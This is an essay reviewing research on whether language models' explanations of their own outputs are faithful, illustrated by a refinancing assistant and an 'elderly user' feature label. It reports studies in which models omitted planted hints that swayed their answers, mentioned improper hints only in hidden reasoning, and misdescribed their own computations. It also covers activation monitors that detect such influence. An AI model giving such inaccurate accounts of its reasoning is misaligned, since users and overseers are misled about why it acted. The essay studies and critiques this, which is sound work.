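Language models tend to broaden findings when they summarize them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the originals in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and most models did so even when prompted to be accurate. Broader conclusions are not necessarily causal, but a model that drops "in this sample" from a study's findings could also turn "this feature is often active in conversations with older people" into "you are elderly".

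Rewriting also tends to make claims sound more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or simplify single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. In one report, the radiologist gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding, and Qwen3-8B's paraphrase stated it as the explanation. Depending on the model and the task, 12.5 to 75.3 percent of the rewritten sentences differed from the original in certainty. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Instructing the models to preserve certainty reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

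Another language model judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain. People agree only weakly about this, so the exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable, but the model's judgments matched the average human opinion better than a typical person's did.

The effect can build up over several rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. A feature label may go through similar steps. One model writes it from sample passages, another may shorten it for display, and the chatbot then rephrases it for the user. At each step, the model could drop a qualifier such as "may" or "often".

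Language models can also infer causes from names. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) reports a test in which models had to judge whether a drink affected people's health. The models attributed health effects to the brand name, although the brand had no causal role and people's lifestyle and health awareness were confounders. This example doesn't show how often models make this mistake, but labels such as "elderly user" and "financial risk" are far more suggestive next to a question about a loan than a brand name is next to a question about health.

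*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on causal claims. Okumura wrote six scenarios in which organisations' use of generative AI was correlated with some outcome, but the evidence could not show that one caused the other. He gave four models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models) two versions of each scenario, one calling for academic scrutiny of the evidence and the other for practical advice. He then assessed whether each reply showed what he calls causal caution, which means acknowledging that the evidence can't establish a cause, naming a specific problem such as a confound, and proposing further tests.

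The models showed causal caution in 91.7 to 100 percent of replies to the academic version, but in only 6.7 to 18.3 percent of replies to the practical version. When practical prompts requested a recommendation or a rationale, only one of the 200 replies was cautious. The definition of causal caution is demanding, and a reply that merely said "may" would probably not meet it. But the same definition applied to both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

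A user who asks "why did you advise me against the loan?" is asking for a rationale, and the models in Okumura's experiment showed almost no caution when given that kind of prompt. They could still identify the problem. When Okumura followed up with a single sentence telling them to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", caution returned in 71.4 to 100 percent of cases. But that sentence tells the model what to look for, and a user who doesn't know that the labels are correlational has no reason to write it.

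## Whether a model can check a label against its own processing

Prompting the assistant to think about causes can make it more cautious, but it gives the assistant no new evidence about the "elderly user" feature. The label is only text in the context. To find out whether the feature drove the advice against refinancing, the assistant would need information about the computation that produced it. Researchers call this privileged access, meaning knowledge of a model's own processing that an outsider could not get from the same text. Without it, the assistant can only judge whether age sounds like a good reason, which another model could do equally well.

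### Explanations that omit a known cause

Researchers can test self-reports by planting a cause of a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that models' written reasoning could consistently omit a biasing feature of the prompt that had changed their answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. According to Eftekharizadeh, when those models used a planted hint, they mentioned it in only a minority of cases.

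A model can also misdescribe its method. When Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, they found several mechanisms, including one that estimated a sum near 92. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* notes that the same model correctly reported its steps for another problem, which involved a square root, a multiplication and rounding down. In both cases the model gave the textbook explanation, so the correct report is weak evidence that it had access to its own steps.

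Newer models still do badly on such tests. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models questions along with a user's suggested answer. Each model had to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four runs without the suggestion. It was non-influential if the model had answered differently, or gave the suggested answer at least three times without it. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

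½ [P(names the suggestion | influential) + P(does not name it | non-influential)].

A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion, never names it or guesses at random. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named the suggestion in only 1 to 31 percent of the cases in which it made a difference. GPT-5 mini named it in 71 percent of those cases, but also in 65 percent of the cases in which it made no difference, so it scored 0.53. The figures for GPT-5.5 were 55 and 23 percent, and it scored 0.66.

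A rule that names the suggestion whenever it matches the answer scored 0.76 to 0.89 in the same study, without access to a model's processing. It does well because models rarely give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. But the rule doesn't distinguish matching answers that depended on the suggestion from those the model would have given anyway. The same problem arises with the refinancing assistant, because "elderly user" fits cautious advice whether or not that feature contributed to the advice.

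The way a label reaches the model may make omissions more likely. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, and a question on which those preferences might affect the answer, such as one about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, all 15 models were less likely to mention in their reasoning that they had decided to tailor it if the information came from the tool. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Asking the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in only seven of them.

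Feature labels would also come from software, not from the user. However, a label like "elderly user" is explicit, and every model recorded its decision more often when the preference was explicit than when it had to infer the preference from emails or browsing history. The study measures whether the reasoning records a decision, not whether the preference caused the answer.

The reply that users see can omit influences that the model's reasoning mentions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a reasoning model. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the model mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8 percent of cases. When the hint was improper, such as a leaked answer key, the model mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7 percent of cases. These figures come from keyword matching, and results can depend on the method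 used. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of 12 reasoning models, one classifier rated 69.7 percent of the reasoning as faithful and another rated 82.6 percent as faithful.

### Whether an explanation uses a cause it does not mention

An explanation may omit a cause because the computation that produced the explanation never used that cause, or because it used the cause without naming it. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations of the models whose answers shifted when an expert endorsed a wrong option but whose explanations rarely mentioned the expert. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert most often, but it did so more after resisting the expert's choice (16.7 percent of cases) than after following it (3.1 percent).

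Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at the wrong option X and ended the prompt with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The next step was to compare prompts in which the expert had chosen X with prompts in which the expert had chosen another wrong option, X′. The effect of editing an activation is

Δ = ⟨p* − p, u⟩ / ⟨p′ − p, u⟩.

Here p lists the model's probabilities for the first token of the explanation, p* lists them after the edit, and p′ lists them when the prompt names X′ instead. The vector u is the change in log-probabilities between the two prompts. An edit with Δ = 1 therefore moves the model's output as far towards its output under the second prompt as changing the expert's choice in the prompt does.

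Three methods produced promising results that failed closer checks:

- **Finding the important components.** A few parts of the model seemed to carry most of the expert's effect on the explanation. On separate data, however, they had only 1.85 times the effect of random parts, short of the factor of 2 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance.
- **Copying activations.** Activations copied from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it changed the output by 0.194. Activations from a run in which the expert had chosen X′ changed it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect came from inserting foreign activations of any kind.
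- **Editing a direction.** The third method looked for directions in the activations that encode the expert's choice.

To find these directions, Eftekharizadeh modelled the difference between the activations for the two prompts of question i as

hᵢ(X′) − hᵢ(X) = β_X′ − β_X + εᵢ,

where each option has its own vector β and εᵢ is whatever remains. The direction v from X to X′ is β_X′ − β_X, scaled to length 1. On new questions, the fitted vectors reproduced these differences very well, with R² between 0.94 and 0.97 in all four models (1 would be perfect). One edit removed the direction from the activation, as in amnesic probing. Another gave the activation the amount of v it would have had if the expert had chosen X′.

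As a control, Eftekharizadeh repeated the fitting procedure with the option labels scrambled. The resulting direction contains no information about which option the expert chose, so any effect it has must come from something else. A model passed if its real direction had a clear effect and the control reproduced less than half of that effect, after allowing for sampling error.

| Model | Edit | Effect, as a percentage of actually changing the expert's choice | Result |
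|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Removing the direction | 0.00 | No measurable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | Setting it to the value for X′ | 0.01 | Failed, and the effect was negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Removing the direction | 0.28 | Failed, because the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Setting it to the value for X′ | 0.05 | Passed |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled control showed that the fitting procedure itself could produce most of the direction's effect. The result had looked causal at first because the direction had a larger effect than a random direction with similar geometry in all three repetitions, and many studies would have stopped at that comparison.

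Llama-3.2-1B passed this test, but the edits along its real direction were about 3 times as large as those along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one, which could explain their larger effect. Changing the expert's choice from X to X′ also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The same model failed when Eftekharizadeh removed the direction instead.

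Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access is "not established", which is weaker than saying that the explanations lack it. The direction edits changed one direction at one token, in the layer where the expert's choice was easiest to read. In at least two of the models, this was one of the first few layers, where activations still closely reflect the words of the prompt. When writing an explanation, a model could use the expert's choice through later layers or through several tokens at once. The explanations also often justified an answer the model had not chosen.

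The result matters for feature labels because a label that appears in the context would be just as easy to read from the activations. A probe might detect "elderly user" even when the assistant writes its explanation only because those words are in the prompt.

### Detecting an added concept

Experiments with added concepts provide better evidence of access, because the text contains no clue to the right answer. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told Claude Opus 4.1 that they might inject a "thought" into its activations. In some trials they then added a concept's direction, and the model sometimes reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly. According to the paper, the rest of such a reply may be invented.

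This ability varies by concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts and found that the model detected 242 of them at least 32 percent of the time and the other 258 less often. Detecting that a concept has been injected also seems to differ from identifying which concept it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models' wrong guesses had no conceptual relation to the injected concept, and models named the concept correctly much less often when the researchers stopped steering them before they replied. The paper suggests that the model detects something unusual, and that the steering then pushes it towards talking about the concept. A model that could detect only that something was unusual could not confirm that a feature specifically represented "elderly user".

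In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an altered activation from an odd prompt. They added a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but told the model that it was obsessed with a topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported an injection in ordinary trials and detected a fair number of real ones, but they also reported injections in the trials with the odd prompt. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success on the original test doesn't prove introspection, not that models lack it. They could not run their test on the version of Claude used in the original study.

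Self-correction can also look like inner monitoring when it is mostly a reaction to text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B towards irrelevant topics. The steered model interrupted itself in 3.8 percent of replies with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and gave a better answer. But when the steered and unsteered models both had to continue a reply that had already gone off topic, the unsteered model corrected itself more often.

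Text in the prompt can also make a model more likely to report what it detects. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which normally denied any injection. Its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, but these faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks information about its own state.

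### Learning to report a feature's score from examples

The neurofeedback experiments in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* are a closer match to a line of feature labels, because they show models labels computed from their own activations. Each example pairs a sentence about a moral or immoral act with a label based on the model's activations along one direction. In one version, that direction comes from a probe for immoral acts. In another, it is a principal component, one of the directions along which the activations vary most. Llama-3.1-8B predicted labels for new sentences better as it saw more examples, and it learned the probe's direction fastest, but its accuracy stayed well below what the activations would allow.

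Singh and colleagues showed that a model could predict the labels without examining its activations. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent each word before the first layer processes the text. For the principal components, these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

The researchers also shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction still exists in the activations, so a model that could read its own activations might learn to report it, but it no longer corresponds to anything obvious in the text. The models' accuracy at reporting it fell almost to what they would get by always giving the most common answer. In the original experiment, the models may therefore have learned from the text which sentences describe immoral acts, without reading their activations. A chatbot that had seen many conversations marked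 "elderly user" could likewise learn which ones usually get the label without being able to tell whether the feature is active or affects its advice.

### Self-explanations that help predict behaviour

Some evidence suggests that models have privileged access to information about themselves, meaning access that other models lack. *Looking Inward* (2024) reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same information, although they performed poorly on tasks that required long outputs. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also found privileged access in frontier models, but it did not transfer easily between tasks.

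*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used a four-step test of how useful a model's explanations are. A faithful explanation of a decision should help an observer predict what the model will decide in similar cases.

1. A model decided a case, for example whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision.
2. The researchers took a real case from the same dataset that differed in at most two details.
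3. Five other models predicted the first model's decision on the second case, once with the explanation and once without it.
4. The first model decided the second case, which showed whether the predictions were right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 percent, the score is 0.10/0.30, or about 33 percent. The 18 models tested, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, scored from 11 to 37 percent.

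However, a plausible explanation might help even if it came from another source. The researchers therefore replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. Models' own explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, depending on the model family. This small advantage was consistent and also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which write no separate reasoning that they could have copied. Explanations from other models still achieved 88 to 95 percent of the same score, so most of the benefit came from information an outsider could infer from the case and the decision.

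Between 5 and 15 percent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and explained that it avoided active intervention when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Such failures were not generally worse for sensitive attributes. In predictions of people's income, for example, changing a person's age, race or sex did not make a misleading explanation more likely.

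These results support using self-explanations as rough guides to behaviour, but they do not show that a model can identify which of its features caused an answer. An explanation can correctly predict that the assistant will be cautious with older borrowers even if the "elderly user" feature has no effect and another feature causes the caution.

### How much the original activations add

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested whether an accurate report requires the activations that produced the answer. Four open models judged whether the writers of online anecdotes were in the wrong, given a user's hint favouring one answer. The researchers also ran each case without the hint, so they knew when it had changed the answer. They turned off written reasoning so that the models could not consult it.

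They then trained monitors to judge whether the answer would have changed without the hint. Each monitor was a small add-on to the same model that became active only after the conversation ended and could read all the activations up to that point. Some monitors read the original activations, while others read activations from an altered version of the conversation. The table gives their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, with two untrained methods for comparison.

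| Source of the judgement | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report, without training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| How strongly the model preferred the hinted answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Monitor, paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Monitor, same text in a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor, same text with an added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
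| Monitor, original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original activations helped in every model, but by at most 0.014 over the best monitor without them. A monitor can therefore judge almost as well using activations from the model rereading the same conversation in a new format. All the monitors still used activations from the same model, so this doesn't mean that the text alone would be enough.

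Monitors with the original activations often had a larger advantage in harder cases, where paraphrasing the anecdote changed whether the hint mattered. The model's preference for the hinted answer was much less predictive in these cases, and its AUC fell by up to 0.275. The experiment covered only choices between two answers, so the advantage might differ for a long reply about a loan.

The largest gap in the table is between the models' own reports and everything else. The information needed to judge the hint's influence was available, but the models used it poorly when simply asked. Training can improve such reports, but a label in the prompt does not train the model to use that information.

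### What a label adds to a self-report and what it hides

A label can remind the assistant of a cause it would otherwise have omitted, and omission is the most common error in the hint experiments. But a label will probably also make the assistant name causes that had no effect. Suppose "elderly user" is active in 100 conversations and affects the advice in 20 of them. The rates below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

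| | Without the label in the context | With the label in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Says the feature mattered, when it did | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Says the feature mattered, when it did not | 8 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Share of these statements that are true | 43 percent | 22 percent |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.55 |

A user who reads "because I saw you as elderly" now has less reason to believe it than before, even though the assistant seems more open because it omits the real cause in 2 conversations instead of 14.

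Showing the assistant a label also obscures where its explanation came from. If the assistant mentions the user's age without having seen any labels, that is weak evidence that age played a part. Once "elderly user" is in the context, the assistant may just be repeating it, so agreement between the explanation and the label is no longer independent support. The assistant probably couldn't tell which had happened if asked, given that the models Singh and colleagues tested confused the effects of a prompt with changes to their activations. Software could preserve the evidence by asking for an explanation before adding the labels.

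An assistant with the right tools could also run an experiment instead of relying on introspection. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models overwhelmingly failed to estimate what they would have decided without a piece of information. The paper instead let them ask a copy of themselves that had not seen that information. The refinancing assistant could remove the user's age from the message and ask a copy of itself for advice, but it would need a tool that can change its activations to test the "elderly user" feature itself.

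## How readers respond to such explanations

When an assistant gives no reason for its advice, the user knows that a reason is missing and can ask for one, or study the terms of the loan and decide for themselves. When it gives a false reason, the user doesn't know that the real one is missing and may act on the false one. Suppose the assistant says "because I saw you as elderly" when its advice really came from "financial risk". The user may dismiss sound advice as prejudice, or trust bad advice because caution seems sensible at 74. Any complaint will be about age, so nobody will check whether the assistant misjudged their finances. Next time they may hide their age, which won't change the advice, and not think to mention savings that might.

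No published experiment appears to have measured these effects with feature labels. The closest is a trial by Karny and colleagues, which displayed trait scores but did not give reasons for answers. The other evidence comes from explanations of forecasts and exam answers, from requests between strangers, and from science writing, so it applies to feature labels only by analogy.

### Explanations taken from another case

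An explanation written for a different case resembles a false label because it is specific and plausible but unrelated to the output beside it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations, using language models instead of human readers for all 2,730 of its judgments.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 used SHAP scores to explain a program's forecasts of one household's weekly electricity use. Both models then acted as judges. In one experiment, they had to choose which of four ranges contained a forecast's error and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the forecast, its inputs, the SHAP scores and the program's usual error.

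| Explanation shown | Accuracy (percent) | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9 | 3.95 |
| Written for a different week | 45.8 | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised judges' confidence, whatever the text contained, but their figures support a weaker claim. Confidence did not differ significantly between real and mismatched explanations (p = 0.12), but the rise from no explanation to a mismatched one was not quite significant either (p = 0.051). All the differences are small on a five-point scale. The accuracy figures are noisy too, since judges with the same information and no explanation scored 41.7 percent in another experiment on the same task.

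Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the other tasks. When the researchers changed a forecast's three most influential inputs, judges with an explanation predicted the direction of the change in 57.9 percent of cases, compared with 53.3 percent for judges without one.

On the last task, explanations made judges worse at spotting unreliable forecasts. The researchers corrupted the household's past consumption data, making it too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones, and asked judges whether each forecast was reliable. Judges without an explanation caught 30 percent of the unreliable forecasts, and judges with one caught 15 percent. The explanations described the SHAP scores for the corrupted data and presented the figures as normal, so even an accurate account of a prediction can make a bad prediction look sound. Judges with an explanation also accepted slightly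 more of the good forecasts (98.3 percent, against 95.0), which suggests that the explanations mainly made judges more accepting.

Lukassen and colleagues think the effects could be larger in people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. This is a guess based on two judges that are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

### Explanations that tell the reader nothing

The human studies that Lukassen and colleagues cite used "placebic" explanations, which are true but tell the reader nothing new. These are a milder fault than a false label, and the researchers deliberately left out false or misleading explanations.

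Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary people to claim Social Security, the US public pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received an empty explanation, for example, that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. Another received a useful one, for example, that the person had a long lifespan and should therefore wait for higher monthly payments. Everyone then answered ten test cases without help.

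On the test, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years after reading useful explanations, 3.05 years after empty ones, and 2.87 years after none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant, but people were about equally satisfied with the AI agent in both cases. A company that asked users only whether they liked an assistant's explanations would not be able to tell the two kinds apart.

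People who received empty explanations were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who received none, which counts against the idea that any explanation pleases readers. Satisfaction depended more on performance. People who made larger errors on the test tended to give lower ratings (r = −0.39).

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes a similar experiment with chess puzzles. An empty explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", while a useful one pointed out that the move attacked the king and a rook at once. The score for a puzzle was

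1 / √(moves × seconds),

so people scored highest when they solved it quickly and with few mistakes. From practice to test, the average score fell by 21.3 percent in the group with empty explanations and by 7.3 percent in the group with none. It rose by 2.2 percent in the group with useful explanations. The three groups again gave similar satisfaction ratings.

The team suggests that empty explanations gave people confidence in the agent, and then in themselves, without teaching them anything. The data are limited, though. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts because people did not finish, took too long or made too many mistakes. On the test itself, the only significant difference was between the groups given useful and empty explanations.

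Other studies disagree about whether empty explanations raise trust. Shymanski and colleagues describe one in which empty explanations made a food-recommendation system seem as trustworthy as real explanations did. In another, they raised trust only when readers thought a human had written them. In a third, they made content moderation seem less biased only when the moderator was human. It is hard to say which of these results would apply to a chatbot that writes "because I saw you as elderly", since it is a machine that sounds like a person.

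### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested people who could follow an explanation but usually could not check the answer. They gave each participant, all high-school graduates, eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, along with DeepSeek-R1's answers, of which four were right and four were wrong. Participants earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgment.

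Each of the five conditions had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw R1's written reasoning, and a third saw the answer with a summary of that reasoning. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation, written afterwards by another model, that argued for the answer. The fifth saw arguments both for and against it. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
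|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 |
| Arguments for it | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 |
| Full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 |

Palod and colleagues call the last column "false trust". They claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it compared with no explanation, but in their own results false trust was highest with no explanation. One-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 percentage points and of right answers by 13.6, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of those accepted. Palod and colleagues attribute the high false trust without explanations to participants' limited knowledge, which left them little basis for judging an unexplained answer.

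The table supports the narrower claim that one-sided explanations made people more accepting in general. People who saw both sides accepted 57.3 percent of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but they were better at choosing which answers to accept. This advantage is uncertain. Each condition produced only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 54.2 and 46.9 percent has a standard error of about 7 points, and the main results include no significance tests.

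Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations and 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided explanations, so readers felt they understood R1 best from text that had played no role in producing its answers. An invented story about age and debt could easily have the same appeal. In an earlier study that Palod and colleagues cite, people who saw responses one at a time, as chatbot users normally do, trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

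The analogy with feature labels is limited because participants judged whether an answer was right, not whether its explanation accurately described the model. In the refinancing example, the advice could be right even if the stated reason was false, and checking the advice with a bank would reveal nothing about the reason.

Suh and colleagues summarise a study closer to the example's subject, in which 306 people judged loan applications with the help of a predictive model. Some of them could ask a language model to explain the predictions. The explanations were persuasive and increased people's trust in the system, even when its predictions were wrong.

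### The word "because" and irrelevant detail

People often cite a much older experiment as proof that the word "because" persuades people whatever reason follows it. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had an experimenter approach 120 people at a university copying machine and ask to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real one ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

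| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 percent agreed | 93 percent | 94 percent |
| Large | 24 percent agreed | 24 percent | 42 percent |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small favours but had no effect for large ones. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically when little is at stake and start to think when a request would inconvenience them.

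The evidence for this is weak, as the blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) explains. The groups who were asked a small favour had only 15 or 16 people each, so the 33-point effect of the empty reason has a standard error of 14 points. Across both sizes of favour, the effect was 12.5 points with a standard error of 11. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication by Valerie Folkes, did not reproduce the result in two studies at copying machines, with 42 and 96 people. Folkes used somewhat different requests, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not."

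Refinancing a house is a major decision, so if Langer and colleagues are right, the user would at least think about the assistant's reason. But thinking about the reason helps only if the user can see what is wrong with it. "I saw you as elderly" has no flaw that a user could spot just by paying attention, as anyone could with "I have to make copies" as a reason to jump a queue.

Technical detail can also make a poor explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with a good or bad explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation just restated this, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some versions added that brain scans linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobe, which explained nothing further. Novices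 and students rated bad explanations higher when they included the brain scan information, but experts did not.

The effect has replicated, though it is modest and varies between readers. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, ran a new version online with 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. They cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect in laypeople. The effect is stronger for how satisfied people feel than for decisions such as jury verdicts.

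For one example, however, they found that irrelevant neuroscience made a good explanation less appealing and did little for a bad one. Since 2008, Väth and colleagues have used this example, about knowing facts, in a lecture for biology and biochemistry students. Across 887 students, the good explanation averaged 0.83 without the neuroscience and 0.28 with it, on a scale from −2 to 2. The bad explanation scored close to zero either way.

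Part of the appeal may be length. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found that people preferred longer explanations and, independently, explanations that included neuroscience. Prior beliefs also affect how people respond. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) found that people judged the same neuroscience study sound when its result agreed with their views and criticised it when it did not. A user who already suspects that banks look down on older customers might accept "elderly user" as the reason without questioning it.

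*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites a finding by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo that people prefer explanations that include a name for the phenomenon, even when the name is vacuous. This is the closest parallel to explaining an output with a feature label. A label such as "elderly user" has more content than a vacuous name, but it too could seem to explain an answer merely by naming something.

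### How readers understand causal verbs and hedges

The verb also affects whether a reader takes a label as a cause. In four experiments published in 2017, Rachel Adams and colleagues asked people how strongly news headlines implied that one thing caused another. Readers rated direct verbs such as "makes" and "increases" highest, followed by phrases such as "can increase". They rated "might cause", "linked to" and "associated with" lowest, and did not consistently distinguish between them.

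If readers treat feature labels as they treat headlines, they would get much the same impression from "your age may have led to this advice" and "your age was associated with this advice". They would notice that both are weaker than "because", but not that only the first is about causes.

Readers infer a level of confidence even from a sentence with no hedge. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident various sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. A plain statement about where two people first met averaged 78. A sentence that began "I'm positive" averaged 90, one with "I would say" 62, and one with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" 55. These are single examples about different facts, and the raters sometimes differed by 20 points on the same sentence. Still, the ratings suggest that an assistant will sound fairly sure of a reason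 it states without a hedge.

Hedges can also make arguments seem less sound and their authors less credible, according to earlier research summarised in *From Delays to Densities* (2024). But readers trust reports of medical research more when they contain hedges. The summary suggests that the effect depends on how much certainty readers think is reasonable. Most users don't know how uncertain feature labels are, so they might take a hedge as a sign of a poor assistant rather than an honest one.

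The most direct evidence on hedging by AI comes from a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. With both kinds of phrase, people still relied on some of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which several other interventions made people rely less on language models overall, but did not help them rely on the models at the right times.

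In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the hedge applied to the answer, which users could look up. A hedge on a feature label may apply only to why the assistant gave its advice, not to whether the advice is right. A user who reads "I'm not sure, but I may have advised against the loan because I saw you as elderly" could easily think the doubt is about the advice itself.

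## When to show a label and how to word it

The company that runs the refinancing assistant could keep labels from its users, show them as observations about the conversation, show only those that passed an intervention test, or show them all with a warning. The best choice depends on what the user wants to know. An untested label cannot tell users why the assistant gave them its advice, but it may be a fair answer if they ask what the system has picked up about them.

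### Keeping labels from users

The argument for withholding untested labels from users is that most users cannot tell a true reason from a false one, so the labels can mislead them and give them little they can act on. The company's engineers can still use the labels to look for faults, and can run an experiment when a label looks suspicious.

Some labels may also be worth withholding from the model that writes the explanation. Van den Bulck and colleagues compared explanations that language models wrote with and without access to details such as the person's sex, age or race. With those details, the models gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively, typically groups that have faced discrimination or that stereotypes associate with worse outcomes. Leaving the details out removed most of these differences but did not prevent false statements, because other facts about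 the person triggered those.

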